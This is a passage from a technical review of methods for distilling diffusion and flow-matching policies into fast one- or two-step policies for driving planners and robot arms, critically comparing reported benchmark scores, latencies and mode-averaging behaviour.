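| Reactive scenes | DiffusionPlanner | Extracted policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test14 | 82.93 | 81.86 | −1.07 |
| Test14-hard | 69.22 | 66.94 | −2.28 |

With replayed traffic, the paper gives two different scores for DiffusionPlanner on each test set. The results table has 89.19 on Test14 and 75.99 on Test14-hard, but the text has 89.87 and 75.53. The 89.87 may be a copying error, since it is DiffusionPlanner's score on a third set of scenes. Either way, the teacher's scores in the table and text differ by about half a point or more, so a gap of that size between the two planners would mean little in this mode.

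Reddy and colleagues report no error bars. The loss of 2.28 points on the hard reactive scenes is the larger of the two, but without repeated training runs nobody can tell how much of it is due to chance. In SRPO's D4RL results, the standard deviation across six training runs was 13.9 points on one running task and above 12 on two of the mazes. Those tasks are noisier than an average over many driving scenes, but such variation is still a reason not to draw strong conclusions from a single trained policy.

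### Reward or extraction?

The extracted policy had fewer collisions than DiffusionPlanner but made less progress along its route. Reddy and colleagues had both replaced the sampler with a deterministic policy and trained that policy on the cautious reward described earlier, which favors comfort and following distance over progress, whereas DiffusionPlanner learned only to imitate human drivers.

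The training reward is more likely than extraction to have caused the more cautious driving, because it would make a stochastic planner more cautious too. nuPlan's score gives progress more weight than the training reward does, so this caution also lowers the overall score. Extraction explains the time saved, since the reward doesn't affect how long the network takes to run.

The cause of the lower reactive scores is less clear. Reddy and colleagues later argued that losing alternative maneuvers matters more when other drivers respond to the car. Their July 2026 version uses the same reward weights but lets the critic choose among 32 sampled paths. It scored 82.01 on Test14 and 67.34 on Test14-hard, recovering only 0.15 of the 1.07 points lost on the first set and 0.40 of the 2.28 lost on the second. Losing alternative maneuvers therefore probably explains little of the gap, although the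 critic's training data also changed between the versions.

Testing two more planners would separate the effect of the reward from the effect of extraction. The first would sample paths from DiffusionPlanner and choose among them with the new critic, as IDQL does. If it also drove cautiously, the reward would explain the caution. The second would be a deterministic policy extracted using nuPlan's original weights. If it still scored below its teacher, extraction would explain the lower score.

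### What other fast policies can represent

A network can run in one pass without being deterministic. In Diffusion Trusted Q-Learning (DTQL), from Chen, Wang and Zhou, the fast policy outputs a Gaussian distribution over actions instead of a single action. To keep the policy near the demonstrations, DTQL adds noise to its action, uses the diffusion model to remove the noise, and penalizes the squared difference between the result and the original action. The diffusion model restores a typical action almost unchanged but moves an unusual one toward the data. The gradient includes the derivative of the diffusion model's output with respect to its input, which SRPO leaves out.

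The policy's bell curve has only one peak and tends to become narrow. In two AntMaze tasks, its width shrank almost to zero unless training also rewarded the policy for giving high probability to the recorded actions. This extra term is a forward-KL objective, so it widens the policy to cover the data. It greatly improved the score in one of the large mazes, which Chen, Wang and Zhou attribute to better exploration during training.

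In a test with 25 clusters of actions and equal rewards in the four corners, DTQL picked one corner. A noise-fed policy trained with a reverse-KL penalty covered all four but also produced actions in between. DTQL scored 88.7 on locomotion and 73.6 on the older AntMaze data, ahead of SRPO on both. Chen, Wang and Zhou suggest that SRPO does worse because its gradient was designed to encourage diversity. This explanation is doubtful because SRPO's policy gives only one action per observation, so its actions for a given observation can't be diverse.

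Flow Q-Learning (FQL), from Park and colleagues, keeps the noise input. A flow-matching teacher learns to imitate the demonstrations, and a one-step policy $\mu$ learns to turn the same noise $z$ into the same action while also seeking a high value:

$$\min_\mu\; \mathbb{E}\big[-Q(o,\mu(o,z)) + \alpha\,\|\mu(o,z) - \mu_{\text{teacher}}(o,z)\|^2\big].$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the imitation. The second term is a squared error, but it avoids the averaging that sent the car into the van, because the teacher produces exactly one action for each pair of observation and noise input, so the student has a single target. The student can still have trouble where the teacher's output jumps from one maneuver to another, because a smooth network may produce an action between the two.

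This term is also an upper bound on the squared Wasserstein distance between the two policies, which measures how far one distribution's actions have to move to match the other's. In the two-peak example, moving an action from −1 to +1 adds $4\alpha$ to the loss. If the critic's value for the right peak exceeds its value for the left by more than $4\alpha$, moving actions from the left peak to the right still lowers the total loss, so the policy tends to lose the left peak even though its network could represent both. Park and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ for each environment, with values from 3 to 1,000 on most tasks.

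In OGBench's large maze, FQL reached 79 percent, SRPO 11 and ReBRAC 81. FQL reached 60 percent on a task that required moving a ball to a goal, where ReBRAC reached 0, and 29 percent on a task with two cubes, where ReBRAC reached 12. FQL's richer policy thus helped on some tasks and not on others. FQL also trains its critic differently from SRPO, using its own policy's actions, so the noise input cannot explain all of the difference between them.

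*One-Step Flow Q-Learning* (Nguyen, 2025) removes the separate teacher. Its policy learns the average velocity over the path from noise to action, so it can generate an action in one step. It outperformed multi-step Diffusion-QL on D4RL. Like FQL's policy, it takes noise as an input and could in principle produce several maneuvers. Benchmark scores cannot establish whether it still produces several after training with a critic, because a policy that always takes the same good route scores as high as one that can take two equally good routes.

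## Consistency distillation into one or two steps

Flow Q-Learning runs its teacher's whole sampler for every training example, because its student trains on the teacher's final output for each starting noise. Consistency distillation needs only one teacher step per example. Yang Song, Dhariwal, Chen and Sutskever introduced the idea for image models in 2023, and robotics researchers adopted it within a year. The student still takes noise as input and produces a plan in one or two network evaluations.

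### Every point on a path has the same end

With a deterministic sampler, each starting noise follows a fixed path down to one clean action, and every noisy point along that path leads to the same place. The consistency function takes any of these points and returns the clean end $a_0$:

$$f(a_t, o, t) = a_0 \quad \text{for every } t \text{ on the path.}$$

At zero noise the point is already the end, so $f(a_0, o, 0) = a_0$. This is called the boundary condition.

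On the street with the van, the consistency function maps any positive noisy offset to 2.5 meters left and any negative one to 2.5 meters right, whatever the noise level. For a noisy offset of 0.50, it returns 2.50 meters, whereas the perfect denoiser estimated 0.31. A student that learned the function exactly would produce a valid path in a single evaluation, with half the cars going left and half going right.

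No student learns this function exactly, because it jumps by five meters when the noise is zero. As with Flow Q-Learning's student, noise values in a band around zero produce outputs between the two paths, though good training narrows the band.

### The training loop

The July 2026 version of *RAPiD* gives a full recipe, using 21 noise levels and DiffusionPlanner as the frozen teacher. One round of training goes as follows:

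1. Take a recorded path $a$ and two neighboring noise levels, $t$ and the slightly lower $t'$. Add noise to get $a_t = \alpha_t a + \sigma_t \epsilon$.
2. Let the teacher take one DDIM step from $a_t$ down to level $t'$. Call the result $\hat a_{t'}$.
3. Ask the student for the clean end of the path from $a_t$, and ask an older copy of the student for the clean end from $\hat a_{t'}$.
4. Change the student so that its answer moves toward the copy's answer.

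In symbols, with $d$ measuring the distance between two paths, the student $f_\phi$ minimizes

$$\mathcal L_{\text{CD}} = \mathbb{E}\, d\big(f_\phi(a_t, o, t),\; f_{\phi^-}(\hat a_{t'}, o, t')\big).$$

After each update, the copy's weights $\phi^-$ move 0.1 percent of the way toward the student's weights $\phi$, so the target changes more slowly than the student. No gradient passes through the copy or the teacher.

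In the van example, the teacher's second step took the offset from 0.56 meters to 1.48. If the copy already maps 1.48 to 2.50, the student learns to map 0.56 to 2.50 too.

A student could cheat at this game by giving the same path for every input, since its two answers would then always agree. The boundary condition rules that out, and Reddy and colleagues build it into the network:

$$f_\phi(a_t, o, t) = c_{\text{skip}}(t)\,\frac{a_t}{\alpha_t} + c_{\text{out}}(t)\,F_\phi, \qquad c_{\text{skip}} = \frac{s^2}{r^2+s^2}, \quad c_{\text{out}} = \frac{r s}{\sqrt{r^2+s^2}} .$$

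Here $F_\phi$ is the trainable part, $r = \sigma_t/\alpha_t$ is the ratio of noise to signal, and $s = 0.5$ is the typical size of the data. With no noise, $c_{\text{skip}}$ is 1 and $c_{\text{out}}$ is 0, so the student returns its input unchanged.

### Why the first step is the least accurate

Near zero noise the boundary condition supplies the right answer. The next level up learns from that one, the level above learns from the next, and so on to the top. Each link adds an error, and the errors can add up. If link $n$ adds at most $\delta_n$, the error at the top is bounded by

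$$e_N \le \delta_1 + \delta_2 + \dots + \delta_N .$$

If each of 20 links adds two centimeters of error, a plan made in one step could be off by 40 centimeters. Part of each $\delta_n$ comes from the student's imperfect fit to its target, and the rest comes from the teacher's DDIM step, which lands slightly off the true path. The teacher's error is harmless in the middle of a mode, but near the boundary between two modes it can put the point on a path around the other side of the van.

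One-step sampling uses the student only at the top of this chain, where the noise is about 125 times as strong as the signal under the noise schedule in *RAPiD*. The student therefore has to produce a whole path from almost pure noise.

A second step corrects much of the error. The sampler adds fresh noise to the student's first answer to return it to a middle noise level, then runs the student again from there, with fewer links below it. Suppose the first answer is the useless 0.31 meters. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the noisy offset becomes 0.16 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.87, which is positive in 57 percent of draws. The consistency function maps those draws to a path on the left and the rest to a path on the right, and a human would drive either one.

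The added noise must be strong enough to hide the first mistake but weak enough for the student to be accurate. At $\alpha = 0.9$, it is too weak. The same first answer becomes about 0.28 meters, give or take 0.44, but the student's training examples at that level cluster 2.25 meters to either side, so the student would be working from an input it had hardly ever seen.

Reddy and colleagues tested how the length of the chain affects the student's score on a running task from D4RL. The student scored 72.4 with 20 links and 46.0 with 80, even though each teacher step was shorter and therefore more accurate with 80. It scored 49.4 when the 20 levels were spaced evenly in time, which leaves the longest steps at high noise. These scores are consistent with accumulating errors, but each comes from a single training run, and the paper's main results give the student only 42.5 on the same task. In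 another run on that task, the student's score peaked at about 45 and fell to about 23 by the end of training, so differences of 25 points may not be meaningful.

### First results on robot arms

*Consistency Policy* (Prasad, Lin and colleagues, 2024) distills diffusion policies for robots that cannot carry a large graphics card. The student model takes a second noise level as input and can jump to any later point on the denoising path, not only to the end. It starts from the teacher's weights, and an added loss compares its output directly with the demonstrations.

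They tested it on simulated tasks with 200 attempts each. The scores are success rates, except for Push-T, where the score is again how much of the target the block covers.

| Policy | Evaluations | Can | Square | Tool Hang | Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, DDPM | 100 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Diffusion policy, DDIM | 15 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Student | 1 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
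| Student | 3 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

The DDIM policy performs too poorly on Tool Hang to be a useful baseline. Compared with the 100-step sampler, the distilled policy with one step scores nine points lower on Tool Hang, five points lower on Push-T, and almost the same on the easier tasks. Two more steps recover most of the loss on Tool Hang, as one would expect if the first step is the least accurate.

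On a laptop with an RTX 3070 Ti, the student took 21 ms per plan in a trash-collecting task, and the 15-step DDIM policy took 192 ms. Both succeeded in eight of ten attempts. The student inserted a plug in 14 of 20 attempts and DDIM in 12, while the student completed a long task with a microwave in four of ten attempts and DDIM in five. These are too few attempts to tell which policy is more reliable. The student used one fifteenth as many evaluations but was only nine times as fast. Solving the latency formula for the two times gives about 12 ms per evaluation and 9 ms for everything else, mostly processing the camera images, so roughly two fifths of the student's time is spent outside the denoiser.

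The student can perform well even when its teacher is mediocre. On the Square task, teachers with success rates of 0.92, 0.88 and 0.84 produced students with success rates of 0.92, 0.92 and 0.88, respectively. Prasad and colleagues attribute this to the loss that uses the demonstrations, because that loss does not depend on the teacher.

Prasad and colleagues start the sampler from much weaker noise than the student saw in training, which raised the success rate on Square from 0.91 to 0.96 with three steps. Weak noise keeps the first output near the center of the demonstrations and avoids outliers. In the van example, however, that center is the van, and the weakest draws fall closest to the five-meter jump. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that stronger starting noise gives more varied behavior, and suggest that the noise added between steps may restore some of that variety, but a one-step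 sampler has no such noise.

ManiCM, also from 2024, applied one-step consistency sampling to policies that take a 3D point cloud of the scene as input. *Score and Distribution Matching Policy* (2024) says ManiCM runs inference faster than the 3D diffusion policy it builds on, but that consistency models often lose sample quality.

### Making the jump later

If the top of the chain is the weak part, the student can skip it. *Hybrid Consistency Policy* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) runs the teacher for the first 25 of its 80 random steps, then uses the student once to jump to the finished action. The random steps determine which maneuver the robot will perform, and the student only completes it.

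The method chooses when to jump by sampling the teacher many times and looking for clusters in the partly denoised actions. It jumps once the clusters are clearly separated, most of the noise is gone, and the distribution is changing at close to its fastest rate, with thresholds set by hand. The table gives success rates over 20 attempts on a real robot arm and planning times on an RTX 4080.

| Sampler | Time per plan | Push-T | Avoiding obstacles | Pick and place |
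|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 random steps (teacher) | 0.54 s | 70% | 90% | 75% |
| 50 DDIM steps | 0.34 s | 70% | 100% | 60% |
| 25 random steps and a jump | 0.17 s | 55% | 90% | 75% |
| 5 random steps and a jump | 0.04 s | 5% | 70% | 40% |

Jumping after five steps ruins the policy on Push-T, presumably because the clusters have not yet formed. Jumping after 25 steps keeps most of the teacher's success, and in a simulated obstacle course the robot still used five of the teacher's six routes. DDIM used only one route on that course, which supports Zhao and colleagues' claim that their method produces more variety. The hybrid's average success rate in simulation was 75.5 percent, compared with 87 percent for DDIM, which contradicts their claim that it is also more accurate.

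The hybrid needs 26 evaluations per plan, compared with the teacher's 80, but at 0.17 seconds per plan it would still miss a 100 ms deadline. The robot executes ten actions a second, so each eight-action plan covers 0.8 seconds. Even the teacher, which takes 0.54 seconds per plan, would be fast enough if the robot kept moving during the computation. On three tasks with only one sensible way to act, the average time to finish fell from 18.6 to 14.4 seconds, and the average success rate fell from 73 to 70 percent.

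### A student trained during reinforcement learning

*RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the best success rates for a one-step student. A diffusion policy learns to imitate human demonstrations, and reinforcement learning then improves it, first with recorded attempts and later with new ones on the real robot. The student trains on the consistency loss during the reinforcement learning, so it keeps learning from its teacher, the diffusion policy, as the teacher improves.

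The student succeeded in all 550 attempts on seven tasks. These included pouring, unscrewing a nut, folding a paper box and folding a towel, which accounted for 250 of the attempts. The ten-step DDIM policy also succeeded in all 450 of its attempts on eight tasks. Before reinforcement learning, the imitation policy with the same 3D input had succeeded 68 percent of the time on average, so the reliability came from reinforcement learning and was preserved through distillation. Most tasks had only 50 attempts, and 50 successes without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6 percent at 95 percent confidence.

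Lei and colleagues did not run the one-step student on the eighth task, removing a squeezed orange half from a juicer, because they judged the test unsafe. The demonstrations contain sudden changes of pose between pushing and grasping, and the student, which is more sensitive to noise, made these jumps worse.

They also write that one-step generation cuts latency by a factor equal to the number of steps, "e.g., from 100 (ms) to 10 (ms)". These figures illustrate the arithmetic and leave out the time spent processing the observation. They measured the gain in task completion time, where the student was 1.05 to 1.16 times as fast as the ten-step policy. Folding a box took 41.4 seconds instead of 45.6, with most of that time spent moving the arms.

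### A driving planner without a teacher

In *ConsistencyPlanner*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) report a similar speedup for cars. In Waymax, a simulator built on recorded Waymo drives, their one-step planner took 15 ms, while a diffusion version using ten DPM-Solver steps took 122 ms. The two drove almost equally well. The one-step planner left the road in 2.09 percent of scenes and the diffusion version in 2.07 percent, and the diffusion version had a slightly lower collision rate.

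The planner borrows the form of a consistency model, including the boundary condition, but there is no distillation. Its loss adds noise $z$ of strength $t$ to a recorded action and asks for the recorded action back:

$$\min_\phi\; \mathbb{E}\, \big\| f_\phi(a + t z,\, t,\, o) - a \big\|_1 .$$

This is how one trains a denoiser. At the highest noise level, the input contains almost no information about which way the driver went, so the best output hardly depends on the noise, and a single step gives nearly the same plan every time. The absolute error used here works better than squared error when more drivers choose one side than the other. If 70 percent of them pass the van on the left, the best output is the left path. If they split evenly, every offset between the two paths has the same expected error of 2.5 meters, so training does not favor a path that misses the van.

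The results do not contradict this, because the test rarely requires such a choice. The planner's route input comes from the human driver's recorded path, which usually determines the maneuver in advance. PlanT, a planner with the same encoder but no noise input, did almost as well. It left the road in 2.29 percent of scenes and collided in 3.08 percent, compared with 2.09 and 2.77 percent for the first planner. PlanT also made slightly more progress.

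### Thirty-two candidates and a critic

Reddy and colleagues moved to consistency distillation to regain the alternative maneuvers that their extracted policy had thrown away. Their July student minimizes three losses together:

$$\mathcal L = \lambda\, \mathcal L_{\text{CD}} + w_d\, \mathcal L_{\text{data}} + w_q\, \mathcal L_Q .$$

The first is the consistency loss. The second, the data anchor, compares the student's output with the recorded path itself:

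$$\mathcal L_{\text{data}} = \mathbb{E}\, d\big(f_\phi(a_t, o, t),\, a\big), \qquad t \text{ small.}$$

This comparison applies only at low noise, where the noisy path still shows which maneuver the driver chose. At high noise, it would train the student to average the possible maneuvers.

The third loss rewards plans that the critic rates highly. *Generalizing Consistency Policy to Visual RL with Prioritized Proximal Experience Regularization* (2024) describes earlier consistency policies that learned by maximizing a critic's value. Here the student turns pure noise $z$ into a plan in one step, and the critic scores it:

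$$\mathcal L_Q = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{Q\big(o,\, \mathrm{clip}(f_\phi(\sigma_T z, o, T))\big)}{\overline{|Q|}}\right].$$

$T$ is the highest noise level. Dividing by the critic's average magnitude makes the weight $w_q$ comparable between tasks. The clipping limits every number in the plan to the range from −1 to 1. Outside that range the gradient is zero, so training cannot keep pushing the plan toward values that are absent from the critic's training data and that the critic may badly overrate. Reddy and colleagues keep $w_q$ small so that the critic steers between plausible plans instead of creating new ones. The loss is computed on the one-step output, but the car follows the two-step output, so the loss trains the final plan only indirectly.

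In the car, two critic networks score the 32 paths from the two-step sampler, and the car follows the path with the highest average score. Results on nuPlan's validation scenes with reactive traffic show how much each part contributes.

| Planner | Score | No-collision score |
|---|---|---|
| Student, one step | 78.00 | 0.890 |
| Student, two steps, critic's choice of 32 | 82.13 | 0.955 |
| Student, two steps, random choice of 32 | 79.15 | |
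| Student, two steps, a single path | 79.20 | |
| Extracted policy (February) | 81.84 | |
| DiffusionPlanner | 82.80 | 0.947 |

The second step is worth the extra 5.8 ms because it adds four points and removes more than half of the shortfall in the no-collision score.

Choosing at random from 32 paths is equivalent to drawing one path, so the two scores should agree, and they do. More candidates help only if there is a way to identify the better ones, and ranking them with the critic raises the score by about three points.

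### The maze tests

Both effects are far larger in D4RL's AntMaze tasks. With one step, the student scored zero in all four medium and large mazes, even when the critic chose among 32 candidates. With two steps, its scores depended entirely on which candidate was chosen.

| How the action is chosen | Medium, play | Medium, diverse | Large, play | Large, diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one drawn | 4.6 | 7.8 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
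| At random from 32 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| By the critic from 32 | 73.4 | 81.9 | 57.8 | 48.9 |

Four or eight steps did no better than two. Reddy and colleagues attribute the failure of one step to mode averaging. The 32 actions produced with one step had a standard deviation of only 0.044, so the critic was choosing among near-copies of one bad action. Two steps raised the standard deviation to 0.081.

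A spread of 0.081 is probably too small to reflect a choice between routes. The actions range from −1 to 1, and two routes that leave a junction in different directions should need actions much further apart. The best of 32 draws from a normal distribution typically lies about two standard deviations from the mean, or 0.16 here. So on average the critic seems to be making small corrections to one way of moving, which can add up over the hundreds of actions it takes to cross a maze. The spread may be larger at junctions.

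Averaged over six mazes, the student scored 76.2 and SRPO 73.6. The student's largest gain, from 82.1 to 94.8, came in the small maze, a U-shaped corridor with only one route. In the large maze with diverse data, it scored eight points below SRPO. Both results count against Reddy and colleagues' claim that the student does best when several routes compete, which they base on seeing the largest gains in the "diverse" datasets. On the running tasks, the student averaged 21 points lower (65.9 against 87.1), which Reddy and colleagues attribute to the fresh noise in the second step. When there is one good way to run, that noise only makes the movement less precise.

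### When the critic overpowers the student

Reddy and colleagues also built a student without a grid of noise levels. If every point on a path has the same end, the student's answer should not change as the point moves along the path:

$$\frac{d}{dt} f_\phi(a_t, o, t) = 0 .$$

The continuous-time student trains directly on this derivative, using the teacher's velocity for the direction of the path. It does not use a chain of 20 links or a slowly updated copy. It replaces the low-noise data anchor by learning the average velocity between noise and recorded actions at every noise level.

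Without the critic's loss, this student scored 82.3 in the medium maze with diverse data and 91.0 on the running task, where the grid-based student had scored 42.5. Adding the critic's loss lowered the medium-maze score to 2.0. In the large mazes, the student scored zero with either of two smaller weights on that loss.

The paper's explanation is that the continuous-time student had nothing to keep its outputs near the recorded actions once the critic's loss began to move them away, while the grid-based student has the low-noise anchor to bring them back. This is plausible but unproven. The two students differ in several other ways, and the velocity loss also uses recorded actions. The evidence comes mainly from the medium maze, since the paper gives no large-maze scores for the continuous-time student without the critic's loss.

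Reddy and colleagues deployed the grid-based student, which used the critic both as a loss in training and to choose among candidates. It scored 83.7 in the medium maze with diverse data. The continuous-time student, which used the critic only to choose among candidates, scored 82.3. In this maze, choosing among finished candidates seems to capture nearly all of the critic's benefit, and it avoids the risk of collapse.

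### Did the recovered alternatives help?

The July student takes 18.41 ms, about one denoising step longer than the extracted policy's 12.41 ms. In reactive traffic it scores 0.29 points higher on the validation scenes, and its gains on the two Test14 sets are similarly small. These gains could come from chance or from the critic's new training data.

A one-step student would take about as long as the older design, the extracted policy, but it scores 78.00 against the policy's 81.84. With two steps, a single path from the student still scores 2.6 points less than the extracted policy on average. Ranking the paths with the critic adds 2.9 points, most of which makes up for that gap.

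The nuPlan scores show that a critic can pick a better path out of 32, which would also happen if all 32 followed the same maneuver at slightly different speeds and distances. They therefore don't show that regaining the teacher's alternatives improved the driving. Testing this would require sorting the candidates by maneuver, counting how often the critic's choice differs from what the extracted policy would have done, and checking whether the car did better in those scenes.

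interPlan should be a better place to look for a benefit. It modifies nuPlan scenes so that the car has to get around construction zones, crashed or parked vehicles and pedestrians, or change lanes in dense traffic, and simply following the lane fails. In February the extracted policy scored 27 there and DiffusionPlanner 25, which Reddy and colleagues presented as the best result for a learned planner. The benchmark has only 80 scenes, so two points are worth less than two scenes. By July they were giving DiffusionPlanner's score as 29, a change in the baseline twice as large as the lead they had reported over it.

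## One-step students that match the teacher's distribution

A consistency student has to learn where the teacher sends each starting noise. If a starting value of 0.50 leads the teacher to the left of the van, a student that turns the same value into a path on the right counts as wrong. In traffic, the paths have to be valid and both sides should stay possible, but it doesn't matter which starting value leads to which side. Distribution matching drops the requirement that the student match the teacher for each starting value. It trains a generator that turns noise into a plan in one evaluation, and it compares the generator's plans as a group with the teacher's plans as a group.

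*One-Step Diffusion Policy* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to robot arms. Its method, OneDP, builds on the same 3D-generation work as SRPO.

### Two scores and their difference

OneDP trains with three networks, all of which start with the teacher's weights. The teacher itself stays frozen. The generator $G_\phi$ turns noise $z$ and an observation $o$ into an action chunk. The third network learns the score of the generator's own outputs. One round of training goes as follows:

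1. The generator produces a chunk $a = G_\phi(z, o)$.
2. Training picks a random noise level and mixes in noise, giving $a_t = \alpha_t a + \sigma_t \epsilon$.
3. The second score network practices predicting that noise, just as a diffusion model does with recorded actions.
4. The teacher and the second score network both evaluate $a_t$, and the difference between their scores determines how the generator's output should change.

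The generator minimizes the reverse KL divergence to the teacher, averaged over noise levels. The gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\sigma_t^2\,\big(s_G(a_t) - s_{\text{teacher}}(a_t)\big)\,\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial \phi}\Big],$$

where $s_G$ is the score from the second network. Each round needs one teacher evaluation per chunk and no sampling from the teacher.

Suppose the teacher's actions form a single peak at 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, while the generator's form a peak at 0 with a standard deviation of only 0.1. At an action of 0.1 and almost no noise, the teacher's score is −2.5 and the generator's is −10. Training moves the action in the direction of the teacher's score minus the generator's, which is +7.5, so the outputs spread out. The teacher's score alone would pull them all to the top of the peak. Once the two distributions match, the scores cancel and the generator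 stops changing.

The noise is necessary because the generator's early outputs can lie where the teacher had almost no training data and its score is unreliable. Adding noise makes the generator's and teacher's distributions overlap. The second network also has to track a generator that keeps changing, so Wang and colleagues give it a learning rate 20 times the generator's.

OneDP also has a deterministic version, OneDP-D, which leaves out $z$ and gives one action per observation. Its noisy outputs form a bell curve around a single point. The score of that curve is exactly $-\epsilon/\sigma_t$, so OneDP-D needs no second score network. Its training loss is SRPO's penalty without the critic, with more weight on the cleaner noise levels. This weighting helps, but not enough in the earlier example with peaks at −1 and +1. With a standard cosine noise schedule, the action settles about 0.6 from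 the midpoint, two standard deviations short of the peak, because the high noise levels still pull it toward the middle.

### From 1.5 to 62 plans a second

OneDP is best known for raising planning speed from 1.5 to 62 plans a second on a V100 graphics card. Encoding the observation takes 9 ms for both OneDP and its teacher. The teacher then takes 660 ms to run 100 denoising steps, while OneDP's generator takes 7 ms, so encoding accounts for more than half of OneDP's 16 ms total. But the robot experiments used a ten-step DDIM teacher, which takes 66 ms plus the encoding, or about 13 plans a second. OneDP is 4.7 times as fast as that teacher. Chi and colleagues had already reached a latency of 0.1 seconds with ten steps on an RTX 3080.

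The simulated tests cover six benchmarks: Push-T, Tool Hang, and two sets of demonstrations each for Square and Transport. Each average covers five training runs with 100 starting positions per run. It uses the best result reached during training, which somewhat inflates every method's score. The real-world tasks, all on a Franka arm, were putting a milk box in a bin, doing the same with assorted objects, chasing a milk box that a person kept moving away, and loading a coffee machine. Each task had 20 attempts, except for the moving box, which had ten.

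| | Diffusion policy, 10 steps | OneDP-D (deterministic) | OneDP-S (with noise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six simulated benchmarks, average | 0.836 | 0.826 | 0.843 |
| Tool Hang | 0.828 | 0.808 | 0.850 |
| Moving milk box | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Coffee machine | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Four real tasks, average | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Average time to finish a real task | 36.4 s | 27.0 s | 25.8 s |

The paper reports 0.83 as the diffusion policy's average on the real tasks, but the policy's four task scores average 0.89. The gain from distillation is therefore about nine points instead of 15, and it comes from a few attempts. The time saved is more convincing, since the average times include only attempts in which all three policies succeeded.

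The two OneDP variants differ by less than two points in simulation, about as much as results vary between training runs. The noise input hardly matters on these tasks, so the simpler, deterministic version performs about as well. However, we cannot tell from these scores whether the stochastic version kept the teacher's alternative actions.

Wang and colleagues report that distillation adds 2 to 10 percent to training, measured in passes through the data. The teacher trains for 1,000 passes, and the student then trains for 20 in simulation or 100 for the real robot. Each distillation pass updates two networks and also runs the teacher, so the added share of computing time is probably higher. In the same comparison, Prasad and colleagues' Consistency Policy needed 450 passes and had an average one-step score of 0.672, against 0.830 for OneDP-S.

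### How a generator with noise can still lose modes

A generator with a noise input could represent both ways around the van, but training can still end with one, for two reasons.

First, the penalty for missing a mode is small. A student that never goes right incurs a penalty of $\log 2$, or 0.69, if the teacher goes right half the time, and only 0.05 if the teacher goes right one time in 20. A smooth network that covers both sides also produces outputs between them, which raise the loss, so dropping one side may lower it.

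The second reason is that, at low noise, the gradient barely depends on how many cars take each path. Close to the left path, the density of plans is roughly a bell curve multiplied by the share of cars that go left. That share is constant, so it drops out of the score, just as the normalizing constant does. If the generator sends every car left and matches the shape of the left peak, the two scores agree at low noise even though half of the distribution is missing.

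At high noise levels, the peaks merge and the shares become visible again. The teacher's blurred plans are centered on the van and the generator's are centered to the left of it, so the difference pushes the generator's plans to the right. At low noise levels, the steep side of the peak pushes them back, so a plan may shift slightly and stay there.

Wang and colleagues expect the reverse KL to favor some modes over others and count this as an advantage, since it had improved results in offline reinforcement learning. Li, Sun and Chen (2026), in *One-Step Flow Policy*, call it a drawback, arguing that OneDP collapses toward one likely mode and loses diversity. Both groups argue from the objective and measure success rates. A direct test would start Push-T from the position where Chi and colleagues' policy went around the block on either side, and count how often the student goes each way.

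*Score and Distribution Matching Policy* varies this design by training a one-step student with two copies of the teacher, one frozen and one that keeps learning. Over 57 simulated tasks, the student succeeded 74.8 percent of the time, compared with 76.1 percent for its teacher. On an A100, the rate rose from 10.4 to 61.8 plans a second. But the student minimizes the KL divergence in the same direction as OneDP, so it could lose modes in the same way.

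### A nearby student plan for every teacher plan

Another way to prevent the loss is to penalize the student whenever a teacher plan has no counterpart. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Flow to One Step*, do this with implicit maximum likelihood estimation, a method that fits a generator by pulling its nearest sample toward each example, without computing any probabilities. The teacher is a 50-step flow-matching policy. For each observation it generates $K = 16$ plans $a_i^*$ in advance. The student generates 16 plans $a_j$ from different noise inputs, and training minimizes

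$$\frac1K \sum_i \min_j \|a_i^* - a_j\|^2 \;+\; \frac1K \sum_j \min_i \|a_i^* - a_j\|^2 .$$

The first term is large if some teacher plan has no student plan nearby, and the second is large if some student plan is far from every teacher plan. Suppose eight of the teacher's plans pass 2.5 meters to the left of the van and eight pass 2.5 meters to the right. A student that always goes left has a loss of 12.5, all from the first term. A student that always drives into the van has the same loss, half from each term. Only a student that uses both sides can reach zero loss.

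However, 15 plans on the left and one on the right also give a loss of zero, because the loss requires both maneuvers but does not fix their proportions. With fresh noise in every round, a student that rarely goes right will sometimes produce 16 plans on the left and incur a loss, which raises the share on the right. This correction weakens once such rounds are rare. When a quarter of the student's plans go right, only 1 percent of rounds have all 16 on the left. The teacher's samples can also omit rare maneuvers. If the teacher chooses a maneuver 5 percent of the time, 16 samples miss it in 44 percent of scenes.

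Dong and colleagues tested the student on eight simulated tasks, with three runs of 300 attempts each. The student succeeded in 68.6 percent of attempts and produced 123.5 plans a second, while the teacher succeeded in 74.1 percent and produced 8.6 plans a second. They compare the student's success rate with 16.3 percent for Consistency Policy. But a 50-step diffusion policy reached only 18.7 percent on the same tasks, so most of the gap between the student and Consistency Policy probably comes from the underlying policy rather than the distillation.

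The success rate rose from 47.3 percent with $K = 1$ plan per observation to 74.1 percent with $K = 16$. The low score at $K = 1$ makes sense, because with only one plan each from the teacher and the student, the loss becomes squared error between unrelated samples, and the student learns the average of the teacher's plans. The score at $K = 16$ is puzzling, because 74.1 percent is the teacher's score on the eight tasks, not the student's.

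On a real arm with an RTX 3070, each of five tasks had 30 attempts.

| Task | Teacher, 2.9 plans a second | Student, 125 plans a second |
|---|---|---|
| Loading a microwave | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Clearing a kitchen | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| Stowing a cube while a person disturbs it | 80.0% | 63.3% |
| Opening a moving cabinet | 0% | 50.0% |
| Grasping inside a moving cabinet | 0% | 66.7% |

Distillation lowered scores by ten points or more on each of the first three tasks, but the student's speed made the last two possible. Speed does not always help more when the scene keeps changing, since someone kept moving things in the cube task too and the slow teacher still did better.

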